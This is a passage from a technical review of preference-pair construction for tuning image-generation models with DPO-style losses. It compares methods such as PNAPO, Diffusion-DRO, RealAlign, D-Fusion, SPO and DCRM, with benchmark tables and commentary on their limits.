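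- For 18,000 pairs, Qwen-Image-Edit produced 20 versions of each edit from different random seeds. EditHF, a scoring model that the team had trained on human judgments, picked the best and worst. The team then dropped half of the pairs in each editing task, keeping those with the better winners.
- For 22,000 pairs, the images came from a collection of edits by 23 models, including commercial ones such as Google's NanoBanana. The highest-ranked edit for each instruction became the winner and the lowest-ranked the loser.

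Annotators then rated the results on six benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Untuned | Pairs from one model | Pairs from several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditHF-1M | 75.39 | 78.36 | 84.26 |
| AURORA-Bench | 83.21 | 84.28 | 85.46 |
| ImagenHub | 75.64 | 76.55 | 79.12 |
| EBench-18K | 73.25 | 73.80 | 74.18 |
| EditScore-Bench | 70.17 | 72.18 | 75.23 |
| EditReward-Bench | 80.15 | 81.17 | 82.60 |

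Training on pairs from several models worked better than training on pairs from one model on every benchmark. The advantage was largest on EditHF-1M, which is also the source of the training images. On the other five benchmarks, pairs from several models produced an average gain of 2.8 points over the untuned model, compared with 1.1 for pairs from one model. The advantage is less clear in EditHF's own scores, which are slightly higher for the model trained on its own images on AURORA-Bench and EditReward-Bench.

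The two sets differed in more than the source of their images. Some of the 23 editing models are very weak, so the best and worst edits probably differed much more in quality than the best and worst of 20 attempts by one good model. Annotators ranked the collection's edits, whereas EditHF labeled the other set. Editing may also differ from text-to-image generation, because all edits of one picture share most of their content.

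Xu and colleagues give a plausible reason for the result, which is that a model trained only on its own output may reinforce its biases and never be exposed to better solutions. Their human raters ranked NanoBanana above Qwen-Image-Edit overall, so the collection contained many winning images that were better than the tuned model's own output.

### The model's own images and their starting noise

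When the model being trained generates both images, the winner is the best of two or more attempts, so it is usually better than the model's average image. Noisy copies of these images are also closer to the pictures the model encounters during generation. However, the winner can't show anything the model never produces. If every image for "seven apples" has the wrong number of apples, no pair will include an image with seven.

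A developer who generates the images also knows the noise each one started from, which public datasets leave out. A rectified-flow model normally uses no further randomness, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the image. Diffusion-DPO mixes fresh noise into the finished image and does not use the starting noise.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, proposed PNAPO, which stores the starting noise $x_1$ with each image $x_0$. During training, $x_1$ replaces fresh noise in the straight-line mixture and in the velocity the model must predict. The rest of the Diffusion-DPO loss stays the same.

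For example, one value in an image might start as noise at −1 and end at 2. Halfway along the straight line between them, the value is 0.5 and the velocity (noise minus image) is −3. If the training program draws a new noise value of 1.5 instead, the halfway value is 1.75 and the velocity is −0.5. The program would then evaluate the model on a different path from the one that led to the image.

Lu and colleagues argue that stored noise approximates the path better than fresh noise does, because fresh noise starts from the wrong end point. Neither reproduces the path exactly, since a real path bends slightly. The argument depends on nearly straight paths, so it applies to rectified flow but not to older diffusion models, whose paths are random and curved.

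#### Data and results

Lu and colleagues started with the user prompts in DiffusionDB. They removed prompts that a toxicity detector flagged and prompts that nearly duplicated others in wording or meaning. They sorted the rest into 100 clusters and took 200 from each. For each of these 20,000 prompts, they generated two images with the model in 50 steps and used HPSv2.1 to pick the preferred one. The dataset includes the reward margin $\delta$.

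PNAPO uses the margin to adjust the constant $\beta$ for each pair:

$$\beta(\delta, n) = \beta\,\big(2\sigma(\delta) - 1\big)\, g(n)$$

The factor in parentheses is 0 for a tie and approaches 1 for a wide margin, so nearly tied pairs have little influence. The factor $g(n)$, where $n$ is the number of updates, stays at 1 for the first 1,000 updates and then declines to 0.5 by update 2,000, which lets the model move further from the reference model.

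The table separates the effects of the two changes on FLUX. It gives median scores on the 3,200 HPDv2 test prompts.

| Training of FLUX | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.50 | 22.95 | 1.175 |
| DPO, fresh noise | 30.84 | 22.97 | 1.185 |
| DPO, fresh noise, adjusted β | 30.96 | 23.00 | 1.197 |
| DPO, stored noise | 31.08 | 23.06 | 1.201 |
| PNAPO (stored noise, adjusted β) | 31.71 | 23.19 | 1.217 |

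Stored noise alone raised the HPSv2.1 score by 0.24 points over ordinary DPO, and adjusting β alone raised it by 0.12. Together they raised it by 0.87, much more than the two separate gains added up to. A further test showed that most of the extra gain came from the margin factor. But HPSv2.1 also labeled the pairs, and on ImageReward the combined gain was only slightly larger than the sum of the separate ones. Storing the noise seems to help, but it accounts for only part of PNAPO's advantage.

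PNAPO also did better on GenEval. It raised FLUX's score from 0.65 to 0.69, while ordinary DPO reached 0.66. It raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score from 0.68 to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for DPO and 0.71 for CaPO, and most of that improvement was in counting (0.56 to 0.71). In a small user study, ten participants each judged 20 pairs. They chose PNAPO's image 72% of the time for visual appeal, but only 56% overall and 52% for match with the prompt. The last two figures could be due to chance.

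PNAPO took 35 hours of training on an Nvidia H800 processor for FLUX and 21 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, compared with 422 and 250 for Diffusion-DPO. Both methods need the same network predictions for each pair, so each update should take about as long, and the difference must come mainly from PNAPO using fewer updates. The figures exclude the time spent generating the 40,000 images.

The method can't use existing collections, because they don't contain the starting noise. It also can't use pairs made with one model to tune another. Lu and colleagues note that they couldn't tune Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on images from FLUX, since the same noise leads to different images in the two models.

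### Stored pairs and fresh samples

Pairs generated by the model being trained are on-policy only at first. As training changes the model, the same prompt and noise lead to different images, and the stored pairs increasingly show the mistakes of an older version. Offline training uses a fixed collection of pairs. In online training, the current model keeps generating new images, and a reward model or another judge labels them immediately.

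Hu and colleagues proposed an online form of DPO called Diff.-NPO. In each round, the previous version of the model generates two images for a prompt, and a judge picks the winner. Write $\Delta = E^w - E^l$ for a model's error on the winner minus its error on the loser. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[\Delta_\theta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - (1-\gamma)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{prev}}\big]\Big)$$

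With $\gamma = 1$, this is the Diffusion-DPO loss on fresh pairs. With smaller values, the loss measures the model's progress partly against its previous version. Keeping the model close to its previous version makes each round stable, and keeping it close to the original reference model limits how far it can drift toward the judge's mistakes.

Flow-GRPO, another online method, does not use pairs. It generates a group of images for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Lu and colleagues chose offline training because online methods need a lot of sampling and careful tuning to remain stable. Online training also fits the images more closely to what the reward model scores highly. Chen and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium higher preference scores but a more uniform style.

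#### Fixed winners and fresh losers

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, combined offline and online data. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, uses a fixed set of good images, called demonstrations, as winners. The losers are whatever the model currently produces for the same prompts, so no one has to label pairs. With $d$ for the demonstration and $o$ for the model's own output, the loss is

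$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \max\Big(m,\; \big(E^d_\theta - E^d_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \big(E^o_\theta - E^o_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

This is the difference that appears inside the Diffusion-DPO loss, without the logistic function. Once the difference falls below the threshold $m$, the pair stops affecting the model, which prevents the error on the losers from growing without limit.

The noisy picture for $E^o$ comes from a generation run by a recent copy of the model, not from adding noise to a finished image. The copy's noise prediction is the target. Just after the training program refreshes the copy, the two networks are identical, so $E^o_\theta$ and its gradient are zero and the update is plain SFT on the demonstration. As the model changes, the loss pushes it away from the copy's predictions more strongly.

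Wu and colleagues used Diffusion-DRO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 500 Pick-a-Pic images that scored highest on HPSv2. The table shows how often Diffusion-DRO beat other versions of the same model on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. A lower percentage means a stronger opponent. SPO is an online method that generates several candidates at each denoising step and pairs the best with the worst.

| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward | CLIP |
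|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 87.8% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 48.4% |
| SFT on the 500 images | 71.2% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 66.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO (offline) | 78.4% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 41.4% |
| SPO (online) | 62.8% | 63.6% | 78.0% | 71.4% |
| SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 64.0% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| SFT, then SPO | 86.6% | 81.6% | 87.2% | 42.4% |

The comparison with SFT best isolates the effect of the fresh losers, because both models learned from the same 500 images. Diffusion-DRO did better than SFT on all four measures. In a user study, people preferred its images to the untuned model's 75% of the time and to those of SFT followed by Diffusion-DPO 57% of the time. Its weak point is matching the prompt, which CLIP measures. It scored slightly below the untuned model and further below Diffusion-DPO, although its CLIP score rose when Wu and colleagues used more demonstrations.

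When training started from the original model, the online method SPO was harder to beat than the offline method Diffusion-DPO on every measure except CLIP, but it was much easier to beat on those same measures when training started from the SFT model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's candidates differing less after SFT, which leaves less information in the pairs that SPO builds from them but doesn't affect offline pairs.

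This comparison is indirect, since SPO also differs from Diffusion-DPO in its judge and in how it forms pairs. A clean test would train one model twice with the same loss, labels and prompts, and refresh the images in only one run. None of these experiments does that, so the benefit of fresh sampling for DPO remains uncertain.

### Photographs as winners

The better of two generated images may still have distorted hands or unnatural colors, and its label doesn't show what a good image would look like. Chen and colleagues therefore designed RealAlign, which uses photographs as winners and damaged copies of them as losers. It needs no human labels beyond the choices that went into the photo collection and the reward model.

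Chen and colleagues started with 25,096 professional photographs from HPDv3. They removed flat images using a simple measure of colorfulness, which left 10,475. The network U²-Net located the most eye-catching region in each photograph, usually the main subject. An inpainting model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 then redrew that region from the photograph's caption and left the rest unchanged. Because the inpainting model is weak, the new region usually looked worse or fit the caption less well. Chen and colleagues dropped pairs of original and redrawn images with a PickScore margin below 0.02, which left 4,041, and kept the 512 whose original photographs had the highest PickScores.

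They estimate a running time of 52 hours on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, including 49 hours to inpaint all 25,096 photographs. Inpainting only the photographs that pass the color filter should take about 20 hours.

Photographs are unlike anything the model generates, so training has two stages. The first brings the model closer to the photographs using Diffusion-DRO, with the photographs as demonstrations and the model's own output as losers. The second applies ordinary Diffusion-DPO to the pairs of photographs and damaged copies, with the model from the first stage as the reference. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second stage runs for 1,000 updates of 256 pairs each, so training uses each of the 512 pairs about 500 times. Chen and colleagues train only a small set of added weights, which probably limits overfitting.

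On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised the HPSv3 score from 5.98 to 6.83 but barely changed DeQA (3.70 to 3.75). The second stage alone raised DeQA to 3.93 but HPSv3 only to 6.11. Using both stages raised HPSv3 to 7.33 and DeQA to 3.96.

Chen and colleagues also applied the procedure with generated images as the winners, taken either from Pick-a-Pic or from popular images on Civitai, a website for sharing AI-generated pictures.

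| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 human-labeled pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| RealAlign, photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| RealAlign, Pick-a-Pic winners | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| RealAlign, Civitai winners | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

With 512 photographs, RealAlign matched or beat Diffusion-DPO on all four measures. But the popular Civitai images did better than the photographs on every measure, and the Pick-a-Pic images did so on all but DeQA. The benefit seems to come from well-chosen winners and the two-stage training rather than from real photographs. However, PickScore and ImageReward were trained on choices between generated images, so they may be biased toward the look of such images.

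Carefully damaging the photographs by inpainting also mattered less than one might expect. When Chen and colleagues replaced the inpainted copies with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the captions alone, PickScore and DeQA rose slightly and HPSv3 fell from 7.33 to 7.09. Filtering the photographs had a larger effect. Without it, ImageReward reached only 0.22. Increasing the number of pairs from 256 to 512 improved most scores, but adding more helped little.

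On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RealAlign raised HPSv3 from 10.03 to 12.77 and DeQA from 4.09 to 4.26, while Diffusion-DPO raised HPSv3 only to 10.79 and lowered DeQA to 3.96. The HPSv3 result probably overstates the improvement, since that reward model was trained on HPDv3, the source of the photographs. In a user study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, participants also favored RealAlign. The advantage extended to anime and concept art, styles that photographs don't show. In each style, most participants preferred RealAlign's images to the untuned model's on 11 of 15 prompts. These samples are too small to establish how large the advantage is.

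RealAlign can also be applied after other preference training. Chen and colleagues used it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Diffusion-DPO and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO, and it improved every score they measured. In their sample images, it also reduced some of the uniform style that Flow-GRPO had produced and made the lighting more realistic and the colors more natural.

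## Pairs that differ in one respect

Two images generated from different random seeds usually differ in background, layout, lighting and style, as well as in whatever made one of them better. Even with better images, the preference label records only which one won, so training spreads the credit over all the differences. Several research groups avoid this by building visually matched pairs, whose images differ only in the respect that makes one better.

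### How irrelevant differences mislead training

Suppose images vary in only two features, fidelity and background, and people care only about fidelity. In one pair, the winner shows a better-formed animal and happens to show a forest instead of a city. Diffusion-DPO weights all pairs equally at the start, so in this simplified setting the model shifts toward each feature in proportion to its average difference between winners and losers. If both differences in this pair count as 1, training on it alone shifts the model toward forests as much as toward well-formed animals.

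More pairs correct the mistake if the backgrounds are random. A second pair with the backgrounds reversed, (1, −1), brings the average to (1, 0). Over $n$ pairs, the average fidelity difference stays at 1, while the leftover background difference is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $d$ independent irrelevant features, the combined leftover difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 400 such features, 100 pairs leave an irrelevant difference twice as large as the relevant one. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 40,000 pairs, whereas a single matched pair leaves no irrelevant difference.

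Averaging over many pairs does not remove the effect of an irrelevant feature that tends to accompany the winner. In Pick-a-Pic, images from Dreamlike usually beat those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so adding pairs only strengthens the association between winning and Dreamlike's style.

Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Di3PO* how matching changes the gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss. Standard implementations add the same noise to both images, so the noisy copies are identical wherever the images are. The network's errors there are nearly identical too. Because the loss subtracts one image's gradient from the other's, the contributions from matching regions nearly cancel, and the remaining gradient comes mostly from the region where the images differ. The cancellation is only approximate because the network's prediction at each location also depends on the rest of the picture.

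### D-Fusion

*D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) makes matched pairs from a model's own images. For each prompt, it takes a reference image that fits the prompt well and a base image, generated from different noise, that fits it poorly. It combines them into a target image that should fit the prompt like the reference but otherwise look like the base. The target then becomes the winner and the base the loser.

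#### Finding the relevant region

The method works on the attention layers of the denoising network, which combine information from different places. For each location in the picture, the network computes a query vector. It compares the query with a set of key vectors and uses the results to take a weighted average of matching value vectors:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right)V$$

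In cross-attention, the keys and values come from the words of the prompt, so the weights show which locations relate to which word. In self-attention, the keys and values come from the other locations in the picture.

D-Fusion records the model's cross-attention weights on a 16 by 16 grid while the model generates the reference image. For each word that names an object, it marks the locations where that word's weight exceeds a threshold. For "a cat eating a sandwich", the thresholds are 0.03 for the cat and 0.005 for the sandwich. It then combines the marked locations into a mask $M_t$ for each denoising step $t$. Someone has to choose the thresholds for each prompt by looking at a few sample images, although rough values are enough.

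#### Fusing the two images

The target image starts from the same noise as the base image. As the model denoises it, D-Fusion replaces the keys and values in the self-attention layers:

$$K_{\text{new}} = M_t \circ K^{r} + (1-M_t)\circ K^{a}, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = M_t \circ V^{r} + (1-M_t)\circ V^{a}$$

Here $r$ is the reference, $a$ is the target, and $\circ$ is multiplication at each location. The target takes its keys and values from the reference inside the mask and uses its own outside it. It uses its own queries everywhere. Together with the shared starting noise, this preserves much of the base image's background and layout.

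Applying the replacement at every denoising step and in every layer of the network usually gives poor images, so D-Fusion leaves the first two of the 20 steps and the early layers unchanged.

The fusion sometimes fails, so CLIP scores the result. If the target scores lower than the reference, the reference replaces it as the winner. Some training pairs are therefore unmatched. Making a matched pair takes about twice as much generation as making an unmatched one, because the model has to run the reference again to record its attention and then generate the target.

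#### Keeping the denoising path

D-Fusion uses a DPO loss that, like D3PO's, compares the actual denoising steps that led to each image. An image editor could also produce a corrected copy of the base image, but that copy would have no such steps. D-Fusion makes its changes during generation, so it can save every intermediate image of the target.

Hu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the missing steps by DDIM inversion, which works backward from a finished image to an estimate of its starting noise. Training on these reconstructed paths brought no noticeable improvement. Inversion relies on the approximation that the network's noise prediction barely changes from one step to the next, and the resulting errors add up.

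Edited images can still be used for preference tuning. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO only needs to add noise to finished images, and the methods below use it successfully on edited or separately generated pairs.

#### What D-Fusion achieved

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and three prompt templates: an animal doing something ("a cat eating a sandwich"), an object with a color and material ("a white and marble bus"), and two objects in a spatial relation. Each template had 40 prompts for training and 40 others for testing. In each training round, the model generated new images, CLIP ranked them, and the better half for each prompt served as references for the worse half. Processing 25,600 images took about 30 hours on consumer graphics cards.

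The table gives the average CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, for 1,280 images per template on the test prompts.

| Model | Actions | Colors and materials | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.3725 | 0.3396 | 0.3213 |
| DPO | 0.3733 | 0.3407 | 0.3230 |
| DPO with D-Fusion | 0.3758 | 0.3446 | 0.3276 |

D-Fusion improves CLIPScore over the untuned model about four times as much as plain DPO does, but still by 2% at most. CLIPScore was also used to choose the winners and losers in the training pairs, so the models may partly have learned to raise that score. There is some independent support from a human test, in which 22 raters chose the best-fitting of three images, one from each model, and favored D-Fusion on all three templates.

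The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of matching. A target replaces the reference only if it scores at least as high, so D-Fusion's winners have higher CLIP scores on average than plain DPO's. Part of the gain could come from these better winners.

### A controlled test with misspelled words

Reddy and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, on the task of rendering text in images. Their procedure asks a generator for a diptych, a single wide picture with two panels:

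1. A program misspells a word by changing 20% of its characters.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 writes a detailed description of a background.
3. Google's image generator Imagen 3 draws two panels with this background, one containing the correct word and the other the misspelled one.
4. A program finds the border and splits the picture into a winner and a loser.
5. Gemini checks that the backgrounds match and that the words differ, and the team discards pairs that fail.

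The procedure needs no reward model, because the way each pair is made determines its label. The team trained SDXL on 300 such pairs for 900 updates of 16 pairs, or 48 passes through the data. For comparison, they also trained SDXL on pairs whose winner and loser came from separate prompts and had different backgrounds.

They then generated images for 2,000 new prompts, read the text with character-recognition software, and computed the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words requested. The last column shows the result for the best of four images per prompt.

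| Model and training | Word error rate, average | Word error rate, best of four |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, untuned | 0.722 | 0.468 |
| SDXL, SFT on the winners | 0.721 | 0.474 |
| SDXL, DPO with different backgrounds | 0.745 | 0.531 |
| SDXL, DPO with matched pairs | 0.646 | 0.383 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, untuned | 0.676 | 0.424 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DPO with matched pairs | 0.576 | 0.325 |

Training SDXL on matched pairs clearly improved it, while training on pairs with different backgrounds made it slightly worse. The winners came from a stronger generator, but imitation can't explain the gain, because SFT on the same winners had almost no effect. These results are the best evidence that matching itself helps image models. The scorer was character-recognition software that played no part in building the pairs.

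The test favors matching. A misspelled word occupies a small area, and the correct version is unambiguous. There were also very few pairs, which is when irrelevant differences should do the most damage. The advantage would probably shrink with hundreds of thousands of pairs. Even the tuned SDXL made more errors on average than the untuned model did when a program picked the best of its four attempts, although generating four images takes four times as much compute at every use.

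#### When matching is not enough

Other experiments suggest that the standard loss doesn't always make good use of matched pairs. *FocusDPO* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses personalized generation, in which a model has to reproduce a particular subject from a reference picture. The researchers built 10,000 pairs by segmenting the subject in a good image and having an inpainting model redraw only that region, so the winner and loser share their background.

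Jin and colleagues measured how closely the generated subject resembles the reference with DINO, a network that compares images by their visual features. Ordinary DPO on these matched pairs raised the score of UNO, a personalization model based on FLUX, only from 0.760 to 0.764. A loss that counts errors mainly in the parts of the subject that are detailed or don't yet match the reference raised it to 0.802. Matching was therefore not sufficient in this case, but it may still have helped, since they did not train on unmatched pairs for comparison.

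*InpaintDPO* (2025) reports a related problem in a task where the user supplies the foreground and the model fills in the background. Because the winner and loser contain the same foreground, the standard loss trains the model toward and away from it at once. According to the paper, the resulting gradients conflict instead of canceling harmlessly. *InpaintDPO* therefore applies the preference loss only to the background and uses ordinary training on the foreground. When the people building the pairs already know which region differs, as with any inpainted pair, a mask that limits the preference loss to that region is easy to add.

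### Editing an image according to a critique

Misspelled words and redrawn subjects are faults that the builder chose in advance. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, instead look for the faults that each image already has. (Their method is unrelated to Diffusion-RPO.) It turns one generated image into a pair:

1. The vision-language model LLaVA-Critic compares the image with its prompt and writes a critique.
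2. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, turns the critique into two or three editing instructions of at most eight words each.
3. ControlNet, a network that generates an image under the guidance of another, redraws the picture. It receives the original image together with the prompt and the instructions.
4. A reward model compares the two versions and labels the winner.

The last step is necessary because edits often fail. Only about 60% of the edited images scored higher than their originals on ImageReward. The other edited images are still paired with their originals, but as the losers.

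GPT-4o gave better instructions when it used a critique from LLaVA-Critic than when it looked at the image directly, but worse ones when it first wrote the critique itself.

Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs and then on 100,000 edited pairs. They compared the resulting model with one trained on 200,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
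|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.33 | 0.173 | 5.949 |
| 100,000 human-labeled pairs | 20.66 | 0.278 | 6.044 |
| 200,000 human-labeled pairs | 20.74 | 0.364 | 6.088 |
| 100,000 human-labeled, then 100,000 edited | 20.75 | 0.440 | 6.113 |
| 100,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs relabeled by ImageReward | 20.45 | 0.391 | 6.097 |

On PickScore, the edited pairs helped about as much as another 100,000 human-labeled pairs, and on ImageReward they helped more. But relabeling the first 100,000 pairs with ImageReward also raised the ImageReward score, from 0.278 to 0.391, so much of the advantage could come from the labeler. On SDXL, the edited pairs raised ImageReward from 0.918 to 0.935 and slightly lowered PickScore.

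These results also do not show how much the similarity of the two images contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with unmatched pairs labeled by the same reward model. The experiment mainly shows that editing is a workable way to extend an existing collection.

### Branching from one noisy image

A third approach pairs images that share most of their generation history. Liang, Yuan and colleagues introduced step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), the online method compared with Diffusion-DRO, in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*. They aimed to improve visual detail, which layout differences between separately generated images tend to obscure.

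Partway through generating an image, the model has a noisy picture $x_t$. A denoising step normally adds some randomness, so repeating it four times from $x_t$ gives four slightly different candidates for the next picture, $x_{t-1}$. A preference model trained to rate noisy images scores them, and the best and worst become the winner and loser of a preference pair. Generation then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. Always continuing from the winner gave far worse results, because the model was then trained on too narrow a range of intermediate pictures.

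Each candidate comes from a bell-shaped distribution around a mean $\mu_\theta$, which the network predicts from $x_t$. Both candidates have the same $x_t$, so they also have the same mean. Writing $v_t$ for the variance of the step, the quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\frac{\beta}{v_t}\,\big(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l\big)\cdot\big(\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

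The loss falls as the model's prediction moves away from the reference model's prediction in the direction from the losing candidate to the winning one. Everything the candidates share cancels exactly, whereas in DPO on finished images the shared regions cancel only approximately.

The table compares versions of SDXL.

| Model | PickScore | Aesthetics | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, untuned | 21.95 | 5.950 | 53.4% |
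| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 6.015 | 59.6% |
| SPO | 23.06 | 6.364 | 55.2% |

SPO improved appearance much more than Diffusion-DPO did, but it helped less with following the prompt. In a user study with ten people and 300 pairs of images, SPO's image won on visual appeal in 58% of comparisons and Diffusion-DPO's in 23%, with the rest tied. On prompt alignment, 42% of comparisons were ties.

SPO starts comparing candidates only after the first quarter of the noise levels, when much of the layout is already fixed. The two candidates in a pair therefore differ in detail but seldom in which objects are present, so the pairs contain little information about counting or placement. Matching concentrates training on one kind of difference, so whoever builds the pairs has to make sure they differ in what the model is meant to learn.

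SPO takes less compute to train than Diffusion-DPO. Liang and colleagues report that it took about 80 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 234 for SDXL, including the preference model, compared with 384 and 4,800 for Diffusion-DPO. However, SPO needs random denoising steps, so it doesn't apply directly to rectified-flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

### Reward margin and visual distance

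Matching seems to conflict with the advice to choose pairs with a wide reward margin, which FiFA relies on. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this advice directly. It generated four images per prompt, scored them with ImageReward, and compared training on all six pairs, only the pair with the widest margin, and only the pair with the narrowest. The widest gave the strongest learning signal, and the narrowest made performance worse.

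But a narrow margin is not the same as a close match. The margin measures how much better one image is, and visual distance measures how much the images differ in any way. Pictures of posters show the four combinations:

| | Small visual distance | Large visual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | The same poster with clear and with garbled lettering | A good poster and a badly drawn one with another layout |
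| Narrow margin | Two almost identical posters | Two good posters with different layouts |

The most informative pairs, in the upper left, differ in a way that matters and in little else. Filtering by margin selects the whole upper row, including pairs that also differ in many other ways. Matching alone selects the whole left column, so it includes pairs whose difference is unimportant. A filter can also miss good matched pairs if its reward model does not detect the fault. For example, a general scorer may give a poster with one misspelled word nearly the same score as the correct version.

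#### A measure that combines the two

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure for language models that rewards a wide margin and penalizes distance:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model assigns to the two responses.

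For example, a pair with a margin of 2 and a total distance of 400 has a DCRM of 0.00095. A pair with a margin of 1 and a distance of 100 has a DCRM of 0.0023, so it is preferable despite its smaller margin. However, a pair with a margin of only 0.1 and a distance of 5 has a DCRM of 0.0042, the highest of the three. Its label would be much less reliable, so anyone using DCRM should probably also set a minimum margin.

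Huang and Goyal trained language models on many datasets and compared the improvement on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, with each dataset's average properties. The correlation was 0.59 for DCRM, 0.43 for the margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. Wider margins and smaller distances were therefore both associated with larger improvements.

They then used the measure to select pairs, taking the pair with the highest DCRM from five responses to each prompt instead of the best and worst responses. With Llama 3.2's own responses, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.8% to 24.8%. With Llama 2's, it made almost no difference (22.4% either way), possibly because those responses were already similar.

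A further test on Llama 2 suggests that the margin matters more. Without the margin, the formula selects the most similar responses regardless of quality, and the win rate fell to 14.8%, not far above the untuned model's 12.6%. Leaving out either measure of distance changed the win rate by less than two points, and leaving out edit distance raised it.

The pair with the widest reward gap isn't necessarily the best for training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of 84 trained language models, found that the best pairs usually combined a response whose reward was two standard deviations above the mean with a response two standard deviations below it. With Llama 3 8B, these pairs beat the usual choice of the highest- and lowest-reward responses by about three percentage points.

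#### The evidence for images

None of these image experiments varies margin and distance independently, so nobody has yet shown that a measure like DCRM predicts results for image models. Adapting DCRM to images would also require a different measure of distance. Counting changed pixels would exaggerate the effect of moving an object slightly, so a network that compares visual features would be better. The reference model's denoising errors on the two images could replace the log-probabilities.

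SPO's variants come closest to such a test. When the candidates were all very similar, pairing the best with the worst gave a PickScore of 21.43 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 21.21 for random pairs, although random pairs gave a slightly higher HPSv2 score. A wider margin thus seems to help a little even when the images are closely matched.

The images in a pair can also be too similar. On SDXL, candidates only one denoising step from their common origin differed so little that their labels were ambiguous, so Liang and colleagues denoised them for several steps before comparing them. PickScore rose from 22.85 with one step to 23.06 with four, then fell to 22.95 with six. These differences are small, but they suggest that pairs work best when the images are neither nearly identical nor completely independent. Chen and colleagues likewise discard inpainted losers whose damage is barely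 visible, so that every pair gives a clear signal.

Close matches also carry a risk from the loss itself. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which pairs of similar responses contributed most to likelihood displacement, the tendency of DPO to make even the preferred response less probable. The first-order analysis by Fu and colleagues suggests that the same can happen with images. If the gradients of the winner and the loser are 10 degrees apart, a loser's gradient that is 2% longer is enough for an update to increase the error on the winner.

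Fu and colleagues shrink the loser's gradient in such cases, which should reduce this risk. Their method would combine naturally with matched pairs, but none of the experiments on matched pairs described here tried it.

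## Pairs whose images belong to different prompts

A training batch usually contains pairs from many prompts. DPO compares each winner only with the loser for the same prompt, but a program could also compare it with the losers for all the other prompts in the batch. Sixteen labeled pairs would then provide 256 comparisons, 240 of them between prompts, without any new images or judgments. But no person or reward model has judged these cross-prompt comparisons, so the builder has to assume their outcomes.

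### Relative preference optimization in language models

The idea comes from work on language models. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two requests, one to explain photosynthesis and one to describe why sunlight matters for plant growth. The topics overlap, so a poor answer to the second would probably also be a poor answer to the first. A good explanation of photosynthesis should therefore rank above the rejected answers to both requests.

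Relative preference optimization (RPO) pairs each of the $M$ winners in a batch with each of the $M$ losers, forming a grid. The cells on the diagonal are the same-prompt pairs that DPO uses, and all other cells are cross-prompt pairs. A small network turns each prompt into a vector, and pairs with similar prompts get more weight. The weight multiplies the difference between the two log-probability ratios inside the logistic function.

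The table shows how the choice of weights affected the language model Mistral-7B, which Yin and colleagues trained on a dataset of human-rated dialogues. GPT-4 compared the tuned model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Comparisons and weights | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt pairs only | 72.3% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 68.4% |
| All pairs, 80% of the weight on same-prompt pairs | 69.9% |
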